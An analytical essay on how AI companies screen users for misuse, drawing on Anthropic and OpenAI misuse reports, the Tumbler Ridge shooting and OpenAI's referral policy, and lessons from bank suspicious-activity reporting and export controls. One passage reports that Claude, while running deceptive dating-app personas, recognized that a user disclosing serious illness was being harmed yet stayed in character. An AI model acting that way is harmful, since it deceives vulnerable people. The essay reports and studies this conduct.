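Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It differed from those accounts in how it had automated the work. Automation shows what an operation can do, but a legitimate testing firm may automate its work too. The stronger evidence of malicious intent was that the targets had not agreed to any test.

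Even a real record of lawful work can mislead screeners. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, the extortion group that used a stolen key. This hacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the hacker had also broken into and extorted. Companies pay such bounties to people who report flaws responsibly. If the claim is true, the hacker could have shown a trusted-access program genuine proof of payment for defensive work.

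### What gave other users away

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company selected the most notable and novel ones, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse, but they do show what kinds of evidence can expose a user's purpose.

Some users stated their purpose in writing. One was buying goods for Russian customers, some of them in the government or the defense industry. The user asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and suppliers, and Anthropic says each request seemed mundane. But the user's briefings to a director described the work as a way to evade European trade controls. Some harm may already have happened by then, because the user had Claude help change the recipient of an order described as already shipped.

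Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. A filter that detected only requests to plan smear campaigns would have caught the request about the prime minister but missed the evidence of the larger effort.

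In other cases the chats revealed little. A China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible within any exchange. Evidence of it appeared in the studio's other work, including developer documents for features that hid the scheme from app stores.

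In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character. Both AI systems and companies can recognize a problem without acting on it.

OpenAI's August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes an investigation that also depended on evidence from outside the chats. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. A request for a post praising an institute is harmless if the institute is what it claims to be. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences,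 so either OpenAI stopped it before it did much harm, or it would have failed anyway.

A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group, did its damage before its operators were banned. They targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They stole mail from at least eight organizations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Once investigators knew the targets, they had little doubt about the purpose, but the targets became clear only while the operation was under way.

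Only one case in the September report, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The company credits the models' stronger safeguards with limiting harmful cyber tasks. That may well be right, but Mythos was available only to selected organizations, so fewer people could misuse it. The report also covers only detected misuse, so it can't show whether anyone misused these models without getting caught.

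### Biological research without a clear motive

The September report also describes five biology cases. Anthropic believes they are the first cases of possible weapons-related misuse that any private company has published about its own platform. None involves a known plot, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that the users, who were working scientists, intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking its judgment.

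| Research | Warning signs | Help from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The subject, and plans to do the work at a military institute | None on the blocked grant application; later, editing of research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The subject, a hidden location and an anonymous account | Weeks of help with planning and data analysis, from weaker models |
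| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defenses | An account linked to a banned network of accounts | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| An atlas of animal venoms and software to optimize them | State support, and a region where Anthropic offers no service | Building the atlas and the software |
| Redesigning toxins | A request to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports | Design work and quarterly reports |

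A classifier started the investigation only in the chikungunya case, when it blocked a request involving a grant application. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the military institute made Anthropic suspicious enough to look further. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't sell access, and it banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and the research continued with some help from Claude.

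In the bird flu case, classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these two models over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the models mostly gave clerical help with study design and data analysis. Content screening reduced the harm in this case without anyone having to know the researcher's motive.

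The orthopoxvirus application went to a much stronger model, Opus 5, and no classifier blocked it. The proposed experiment would delete a gene to weaken the virus. The results could help someone develop a vaccine, or show someone else which gene to keep in a more dangerous virus. In the venom case, the stated goal was to find new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also contained starting points for paralytic agents.

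Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. It can enforce its regional restrictions without judging users' intent, but a malicious scientist in Boston would not violate them.

Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive research. If such a scientist applied for trusted access, they would sincerely state a purpose that was false.

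Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent" of users in highly technical dual-use fields. It wants to offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to trusted users, with checks on accounts and institutions and enough stored data to investigate misuse. Its five cases support the conclusion about intent better than the plan to rely on trusted users, since at least some of the researchers seem to have had jobs at real institutions and state support for their work.

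### What the reports leave out

A company that caught 1,000 hackers could publish the same report whether it missed 100 others or 100,000, though its sensitivity would be 91% in the first case and 1% in the second. Some misuse also leaves little to find because certain business customers have contracts under which the AI company stores none of their conversations.

The reports also don't give the number of accounts the company screened for each kind of misuse, so nobody can calculate how common the misuse is or how often the screen flags honest people. The 832 accounts don't show what share of bans were mistaken either, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts they had classified as malicious.

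Appeals provide a little evidence about how often companies ban users by mistake. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 0.1% of the bans and 3% of the appeals. The first percentage would be the error rate only if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, and the second only if users who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those who did. Neither assumption is realistic, because people who run fraudulent accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, while some innocent people give up or don't know how. The company also judges appeals against its own decisions. The figures cover every kind of violation, so the error rate for suspected hackers or poisoners could be quite different.

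Some of the misses came to light after violent crimes. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and injured six, OpenAI found an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and told the police. Mother Jones reports that the user had asked about the fates of school shooters and when the student union was busiest. A boy in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months before he stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025. These cases became public because people were hurt, so they can't show how many similar conversations ended without violence.

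### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure involved a user whom OpenAI had detected. In June 2025, its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and sent it to human reviewers. The account contained extensive descriptions of gun violence scenarios.

About a dozen OpenAI employees read the conversations, according to The Next Web (2026). Some saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account without telling anyone. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that the company had seen no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

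Van Rootselaar also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who came back, but it didn't find this account until the police had released the attacker's name. How she used the account remained unclear.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Another child was gravely wounded, and dozens of other people were hurt or traumatized.

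In a letter dated February 26, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral rule several months earlier with experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Under the new rule, a user might qualify for referral even without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would have reported the June account. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of returning users, but did not commit to reviewing accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old rule. Such a review could find people OpenAI had already judged dangerous enough to ban.

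### From a flag to a response

The automated system worked in this case, and some employees thought the human review did too, but the response failed. A better classifier would have made no difference to the first account, because the people who read its output already had the information they needed to decide.

A ban was also the wrong response to the risk some reviewers saw. It can stop a novice who needs months of help from a model to make a weapon, but it does little to stop someone who has access to a gun and reveals violent thoughts in a chat. By banning that person, the company also loses its best chance of noticing if the threat becomes more serious. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

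A referral can prevent such an attack only if the company flags the attacker and reports them, and the police respond effectively and in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company flags 90% of attackers and reports 10% of those, and that the police stop 30% of those reported. Referrals would then prevent 2.7% of attacks. Flagging every attacker would raise that to only 3%, whereas reporting half of those flagged would raise it to 13.5%.

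Reporting more users also means reporting more innocent people. If the company flags 100 innocent people for every attacker and can't tell them apart, reporting half of everyone flagged adds 40 innocent people per flagged attacker. That is about 330 more innocent people reported for each additional attack prevented. Whether this is acceptable depends largely on what the police do when they arrive.

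The last step, police acting on a report, is the most uncertain one at Tumbler Ridge. Police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they also removed guns from the house and later returned them, although those weren't the guns she used. She had been hospitalized involuntarily and had dropped out of school. A report from OpenAI might have led police to connect these facts to a new interest in violence, or they might have filed it without acting.

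Professional threat assessment tries to make that connection. A team with mental health and law enforcement expertise gathers information from family, teachers, coworkers and others, judges the danger and decides how to intervene. The attacker may have revealed something to each of them (specialists call this leakage) without anyone knowing all of it. An AI company can read months of private conversation that no teacher has seen, but it usually knows nothing else about the person. OpenAI's reviewers knew about the violent scenarios, and the police knew about the fire and the guns.

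Threat assessment also works on a longer timescale than emergency response. Nearly eight months passed between the ban and the killings, so OpenAI's leaders may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. A test of imminence makes sense for an emergency call, but it is much less suitable for someone who is slowly becoming more dangerous, when there is still time for treatment or a conversation with the family.

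The case for involving such teams rests mostly on practitioners' experience. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, interviewed five leaders in the field, most anonymously. They said that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing, and one described half a dozen such cases. These specialists see cases someone has already found alarming, not the far larger number of users who write violent fiction or vent their anger. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, warned that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often responded badly to reports.

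### The rules for telling the police

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI's published policy was that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, states more firmly that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk" to others. OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent, but no longer requires the user to have given details of a plan.

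Under OpenAI's April policy, automated systems flag an account, and trained staff then read the conversation in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Fewer cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the hard ones. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI also has some options short of calling the police. It may notify a teenager's parents about signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify when they might need support. A relative may be more useful than a police officer when a user is frightening but hasn't planned anything, unless the relative is the intended victim.

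*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the first results of the new approach. OpenAI disclosed the figure on October 30 and said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans. It didn't say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, the figure Mother Jones gave in April, OpenAI referred about one in four million of them that quarter. That is few enough for experts to have examined every case carefully, but we can't tell from the total whether they referred the right cases.

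One of the two news stories that OpenAI linked in support concerns a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police alleged that over two months of chats, he discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and a court order then kept him away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had to interpret his messages without their full context. The arrest may have saved the boy's life, but it doesn't prove that the man would have acted.

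OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one that covers the second half of 2026. It hasn't promised to include figures on bans or on referrals by country. It already publishes counts of its child exploitation reports to the US clearinghouse for such cases, and *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. If OpenAI also published the number of violence referrals and their outcomes, readers could estimate how often the referrals were right.

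### Lawsuits and Canadian law

Courts may decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone about Van Rootselaar. Seven families of victims sued the company in federal court in Northern California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, joined them in September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI was to blame for the new suits because it walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

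Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported on September 18 that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the claims. Three days later, British Columbia announced its own suit in California. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, says the complaint concerns the company's failure to notify the authorities.

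A ruling against OpenAI would give every AI company a strong reason to report more users. If a company can be liable for staying silent but rarely for a mistaken report, its safest policy is to report anyone who might be dangerous, as banks do with suspicious customers. The police would then have to find the serious cases among many weak ones. A duty to report only when trained reviewers had concluded that someone was in danger would create less of this pressure, but it could discourage companies from reviewing cases closely enough to reach that conclusion.

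In June 2026, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act. The bill would require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said its effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out the details. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

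The bill must also respect Canadians' constitutional rights. The justice minister's review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), reached the House of Commons on October 19. It lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A law that intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy must go no further than reasonably necessary. This limit would also matter for any future duty to pass private chats to the police.

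## What has financial crime screening shown?

Almost every country requires banks to report suspicious customers to the authorities, mainly to detect money laundering, which means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate. Banks have filed these reports for long enough that researchers can study what came of them.

### From an alert to a prosecution

Suppose a small restaurant usually deposits about €5,000 a week, but one day it receives €90,000 from abroad and sends most of it to another company within hours. The bank's software compares these transfers with the restaurant's past activity and with patterns from earlier crimes, and raises an alert.

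An analyst then considers the transfers alongside what the bank learned from its KYC checks. The owner may have borrowed from a relative to pay a builder. If the analyst finds a convincing explanation, the bank closes the alert. Otherwise it files a suspicious activity report, also called a suspicious transaction report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) cites an estimate by FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, that filing one takes between half an hour and three hours. The bank generally can't tell the customer that it has filed a report.

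The report goes to a national financial intelligence unit, which adds information from other sources and passes it to the police. The police may investigate, and a prosecutor may eventually bring charges.

People often say that 95% of bank alerts are false positives, usually without citing a source. If the figure is right, it implies a precision of 5%, not a false-positive rate of 95%. It also depends on what counts as a false positive. If every alert that an analyst closes is counted, the figure measures how often analysts disagree with the software, and analysts also make mistakes.

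Better numbers exist for what happens after a bank files a report. In *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?*, Aziani and Nazzari (2023) followed Italian reports from 2009 to 2020. Italy's economic crime police analyzed 882,185 of them and shelved almost half before any investigation. They sent others to local units because they might matter for tax or other purposes, and 233,059 to special units that look for laundering. By the time of the study, those units had finished with 194,206 reports, with the following results. (Some reports had more than one.)

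| Result | Number | Share of results |
|---|---|---|
| No interest to the judicial authorities | 118,551 | 60.1% |
| Help for an investigation already under way | 47,505 | 24.1% |
| A request by the judicial authorities to know who filed the report | 15,594 | 7.9% |
| New criminal proceedings | 7,712 | 3.9% |
| An administrative violation, such as an illegally large cash payment | 7,346 | 3.7% |

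Out of all the reports the police analyzed, about one in 19 helped an existing investigation and about one in 100 led to a new case. (Aziani and Nazzari also give a higher total for new proceedings, 8,979, but that is still about 1%.)

From 2010 to 2014, only 10.5% of the proceedings that began with reports involved laundering charges, while 72.8% involved offenses such as fraud, tax crimes and loansharking. If those proportions held throughout, about one report in 1,000 started a laundering case. A bank that screens for one crime may therefore mostly find others, though catching those is still worthwhile.

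### Do more reports lead to more convictions?

In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) looked for a link between reports and convictions across the European Union. They used report counts from Europol, the EU's police agency, for 28 countries from 2006 to 2014, and conviction counts up to 2016 from a collection of European crime statistics. The comparison excludes five countries, including France and Greece, that had no conviction data.

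The median number of reports was about 42 a year per 100,000 people, and the median number of people convicted of laundering was 0.34, which is very roughly 120 reports for each conviction. But nobody traced the convictions back to reports, and some would have happened without a report.

Jensen and colleagues modeled the relationship as

convictions = A × reportsᵝ

A measures how readily a country turns reports into convictions, and β measures how convictions change as reports increase. Doubling the reports doubles convictions if β is 1 and has no effect on them if β is 0. Because cases take time, the researchers compared reports in one year with convictions over the next several years. The table shows their estimates for average convictions over the following three years.

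| What the comparison takes into account | β | Increase in convictions if reports double |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.48 | 39% |
| Lasting differences between countries | 0.76 | 69% |
| Those differences and a common trend over time | 0.18 | 13%, not statistically significant |

The link generally survived when the researchers controlled for either time or country, but disappeared when they controlled for both. They suspect that political pressure explains this. If governments push banks to report more and prosecutors to bring more laundering cases, reports and cases will both rise even if prosecutors don't read the reports.

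The last estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.16, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a β of about 0.5, which would mean that doubling the reports raises convictions by about 40%. The study therefore gives little reason to expect more convictions from more reports, but it doesn't prove that reports are useless. It counts a conviction for laundering millions the same as one for laundering a few thousand. It also leaves out convictions for other crimes, which the Italian data suggest are most of what reports lead to.

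A better test would be whether the reports reduce laundering. Nobody can tell, because launderers hide what they do and there is no comparable world without the rules. Jensen and colleagues quote an estimate that authorities seize less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds, but any such percentage depends on total criminal proceeds, which are unknown. It is also unclear which outcome matters most, since the rules are meant to reduce crimes as different as drug trafficking, tax evasion and terrorism.

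Official reviews of national systems have mostly relied on narrative judgments, according to earlier research that Jensen and colleagues summarize. Some reviews also treat the number of reports as a sign of success, so a country can improve on that measure by getting banks to file more reports, whether or not anyone uses them.

### Why banks report too much

Takáts's model shows how banks can file so many reports that the police learn almost nothing from them. In the model, the government fines a bank if it prosecutes someone for laundering and the bank didn't report the transaction, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer. The government also can't see how suspicious the bank found a transaction, only whether the bank reported it.

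Once the bank has checked a transaction, it does best to report it if

q × I × F > c

Here q is the probability that the transaction is laundering, given what the bank has seen. I is the probability that the government will uncover unreported laundering, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank handles 100,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are laundering. A check costs $5 and is right 90% of the time for both honest and criminal transactions. A report costs $100, and the government uncovers 10% of the laundering that banks don't report. The check makes 10,800 transactions look suspicious, and 900 of those, or 8.3%, are laundering. Among the 89,200 that look innocent, 100 are laundering, or about 0.11%.

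What the bank does depends on the fine.

| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $17,600 | Checks nothing | 0 | None |
| From $17,600 to $892,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 10,800 | 8.3% |
| Above $892,000 | Reports everything | 100,000 | 1% |

With a fine of $1 million, even a transaction that looks innocent carries an expected fine of about $112, which is more than a report costs. The bank therefore reports it, even though it has correctly judged the transaction almost certainly innocent.

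If the police have time to investigate 1,000 reports, chosen at random, they will find about 83 launderers when the fine is moderate but only about ten when it is very high, the same number they would find by investigating 1,000 transactions at random. Takáts calls this "crying wolf."

Takáts's remedies are lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of a report, and the bank wouldn't report everything until the fine reached about $1.8 million. He also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because governments investigate those crimes harder and a bank is more likely to be caught if it fails to report one. If the government uncovered 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $446,000.

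Takáts found the pattern he expected in the United States. Fines had risen over the previous decade, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001. Banks filed more reports, but prosecutions for laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. One false report named Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. The Wolfsberg Group, which represents banks, describes the same incentive in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. It says that its members have gradually lowered their threshold for reporting. A "defensive" report protects the bank from its regulator but is unlikely to help the police.

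The Italian evidence is harder to interpret. Reports sent to the police rose by 504% between 2009 and 2020, while the number of people the police reported for laundering rose by only 98%. The police judged 71% of the reports they analyzed in 2012 to be relevant, but only 19% in 2017. However, they analyzed more than eight times as many in 2017, so the number of relevant reports rose from about 12,000 to about 28,000. The police had analyzed only 28% of the reports they received in 2012, and in 2017 they were working through a backlog. If they had analyzed the most promising reports first, the percentage judged relevant would have fallen even if banks had been just as careful as before.

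More pressure can also improve reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This fits Takáts's model, in which banks need some pressure to look for suspicious transactions at all. Inspections would help if banks had been reporting too little and hurt if they were already reporting nearly everything.

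The model also assumes that banks report honestly, and some may not. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) found that US banks' reporting changed with their business conditions, and concluded that lax banks tend to attract criminal customers. Lower fines would be a poor remedy for those banks. A government may therefore get too many reports from cautious banks and too few from the banks that criminals use.

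### Posing as risky customers

Regulators want banks to match their scrutiny to the risk, so a customer with more warning signs should face more questions. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test whether this happens.

Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) began by testing firms that set up companies for clients. Criminals value shell companies, which have no real business, because a company can hold a bank account without revealing who controls it. *Anonymous shell companies* describes an experiment covering 176 countries, in which the researchers wrote to these firms under 21 email aliases. According to BYU News, nearly half of the firms didn't collect the identification the law required.

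Findley, Nielson and Sharman then studied banks. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), they legally set up companies in places with different reputations. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signaled a risk of corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles a risk of tax evasion, and Pakistan a risk of terrorist financing. The researchers wrote to about 5,000 banks three times each, at least three months apart, to ask what opening an account would require. They also wrote once to each of about 7,000 firms that sell companies and help clients open accounts.

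Some emails included an extra sentence chosen at random. One version said the owner wanted secrecy and would not reveal his identity, and another mentioned penalties for breaking the rules. The emails also gave the company's recent business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Everything in the basic message was true, but the researchers didn't say they were running an experiment.

Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Most of the silence probably wasn't a polite way to turn away a risky customer, since about 75% hadn't answered a harmless question the researchers sent beforehand either.

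The researchers sorted the answers into refusals, offers that required proof of the owner's identity, and offers that didn't. Only the most glaring signals made much difference. A company from Pakistan or a demand for secrecy led to more refusals and fewer offers of both kinds. Most other signals changed little except how many banks answered, and the firms that help clients open accounts were even less sensitive to risk than the banks. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results had expected many more and much larger differences.

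The published version, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), says that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if they did so at all. The rule calls for graduated scrutiny, but when banks did react, they tended to turn the customer away rather than ask for more proof.

Journalists at ICIJ wrote in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) that banks "turn a blind eye" to risky customers. Banks were not significantly keener on a company with $30 million in business than on one with $500,000, as they would have been if greed were the reason. Findley and colleagues think it more likely that banks follow a routine. Large organizations write standard procedures so that employees won't improvise, and an employee with a checklist may ask every company for the same documents.

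The experiment measured how banks answered a first email, and a bank that answers casually may still check the documents carefully later. The signals were also weaker evidence of crime than the rules imply. Most companies in Bangladesh are honest, so a bank that treats one like a company from New Zealand may be ignoring the rules without making many mistakes. Ignoring an owner who insists on remaining anonymous is harder to justify.

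### The case for bank reports

The best argument for the reports is that they help investigators who already have a suspect. In Italy, reports helped existing investigations about five times as often as they started new ones. An investigator who already suspects the restaurant owner can learn a lot from a €90,000 transfer that would mean little to anyone else. Italy's anti-mafia directorate compares every report it receives with records of people already known or under investigation. Between 2015 and 2020, it linked about 27% of roughly 600,000 reports to profiles connected with organized crime.

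Some of this help may be circular. Aziani and Nazzari point out that banks may report a transaction because they know the customer is under investigation. Even then, the police can learn from the report about an account or a business partner they didn't know about.

Reports seem less important for finding new suspects. In 2010, they led to 143 money laundering investigations by Italy's economic crime police, about 30% of the total. In 2014, they led to only 66, about 9%, although the police carried out more investigations overall.

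The other argument is that reporting deters criminals. Aziani and Nazzari cite a study of Italian provinces from 2009 to 2013 that found that a 1% increase in reports relative to the size of the economy was associated with a 0.31% decrease in the laundering cases that police recorded. If criminals stayed away because banks were watching, the reports would have worked even without leading to convictions. But the decrease could also mean that the police were finding fewer cases. The same research group found that too many reports may slow down the financial intelligence unit.

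Jensen and colleagues doubt that reports deter anyone by themselves. Customers don't normally learn about a report, so launderers fear a frozen account or a prison sentence instead. A flood of unread reports might even help them hide. This objection is weaker for checks that customers can see. A criminal who has to show a passport and explain where the money came from may give up before there is anything to report, and that success would not appear in any of the numbers above.

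### What carries over to AI companies

Takáts's argument about fines applies to any company that must report its users, and automation makes the problem worse. A company that develops language models could have one write its reports for almost nothing. If each report cost $1 instead of $100 in the example above, the company would report everything once the fine exceeded about $8,900. If a report cost less than about 63 cents, any fine large enough to make the company check its users would also make it report all of them. A law that punished only missed reports would therefore also need to deter bad ones, for example with a fee or a requirement that a trained person sign each report.

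OpenAI's 200 or so police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 are still far from that point. A full-time employee at Italy's financial intelligence unit analyzed about 775 reports a year in 2020, so one employee at that pace could handle OpenAI's current volume. Italy's unit sent 113,643 reports to the police that year. If AI companies came under similar pressure to report, experts who can now read each referral could face a backlog.

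Banks and AI companies also need to know what became of their reports. The Wolfsberg Group considers direct feedback from the authorities the best measure of a report's quality, but banks often get little. Without it, a bank can count its alerts and reports but can't tell which were useful, so it has no good reason to stop any of them. AI companies could avoid this problem if, while the numbers are small, the police told them whether each referral was irrelevant, added to an existing case or started a new one, much as the Italian records show. That would work for threats of violence and for hacking, but hardly for biological weapons, where there are almost no confirmed cases to learn from.

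A financial intelligence unit can also combine reports about one person from several banks, which no single company can do. The US clearinghouse that receives reports of child exploitation from OpenAI plays a similar role for one kind of crime. A similar body for suspected weapons work could notice that someone banned by one AI company was continuing the same project with another company's model. It would also collect sensitive information about many innocent biologists.

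Banks screen for a better-defined crime than AI companies do. Money laundering requires money that came from a crime, and a court can decide whether it did. Asking how a virus evades immunity usually isn't a crime, and it may never become part of one. An AI company that reports such a question is asking the police to judge a scientist's plans, which is difficult even for other scientists. If bank reports about a well-defined crime mostly lead to cases about something else, reports from a screen for bioterrorists probably will too. Anthropic's five published biology cases point that way, since it banned the researchers in two of them for using Claude from unsupported regions.

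AI companies have some advantages over banks. A bank sees that €90,000 has moved but not what the sender did to get it, whereas an AI company can see a user's attempts to write malware. The AI company can also refuse to answer the next request, which may prevent the harm. Convictions are an even worse measure of success for AI companies than for banks, because stopping an attack early may leave prosecutors with nothing to charge.

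A company's written policy also doesn't show how closely its staff follow it. Findley and colleagues' method would be a good way to check. Researchers could set up real organizations with different risk profiles, apply to trusted-access programs, and record what evidence of purpose each company asked for. If a two-month-old firm with no customers gets the same questions as an established security company, the program isn't screening by risk.

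## What have dual-use export controls shown?

Under export controls, sellers have a harder task than banks. A bank looks for money from crimes already committed, whereas an exporter has to predict what a buyer will do with a machine. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the two orders may look identical. The US government has required exporters to make such predictions for decades, and since 2022 it has applied the same system to the most powerful AI chips.

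### How exporters judge purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods. It publishes a list of products, defined mostly by technical performance, and exporters check whether a listed product needs a license for the destination country. This step resembles content screening because it doesn't depend on the buyer's intentions.

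BIS also restricts exports to specific organizations, which it names on its Entity List. Exporters need a license to send them many products that other customers can buy freely, and BIS usually denies applications. A December 2024 rule added 140 organizations at once, all involved with advanced chips, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

The end-use and end-user check comes closest to intent screening. The exporter asks what the buyer will do with the product and who else will use it. An exporter who knows that a product will help someone build missiles or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons needs a license even if the product isn't on a control list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can also send an "is informed" letter to formally notify an exporter that it needs a license to supply a particular customer.

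A seller could try to avoid these duties by not asking questions, so the regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability." They also let officials infer that awareness when someone willfully avoids the facts.

BIS publishes a list of "red flags" that should make a seller suspicious. One is a buyer who won't explain what a product is for. Another is an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A seller who sees a red flag has to find a credible explanation, stop the sale, or apply for a license. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally take the buyer's word.

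An exporter who looks into a red flag may lose a sale, so it has a reason to notice too few. Banks have the opposite incentive, since they lose little by reporting an innocent customer and so report too many. The rule on deliberate ignorance counters the exporter's incentive, but only if exporters expect someone to examine what they knew.

### What inspectors found

Officials also visit buyers, before or after a shipment, to check that the company exists and the goods are where they should be. BIS carried out about 1,500 of these end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time but still a small number compared with the trade they cover. In 2004, the GAO found that the Commerce Department had done post-shipment checks on 428, or about 6%, of the 7,680 licenses it had approved for countries of concern over three years.

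China often delayed or limited the checks. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would put a company on the Unverified List if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days, and could move it to the Entity List after another 60. By December, about 25 Chinese companies had passed checks and left the Unverified List, while nine Russian companies had moved to the Entity List. The threat apparently made China more cooperative. But BIS moved the Russian companies because it couldn't inspect them, which isn't evidence that they diverted anything. Even a reliable count of bad results wouldn't show how common diversion is, because BIS chooses many of its checks based on suspicion.

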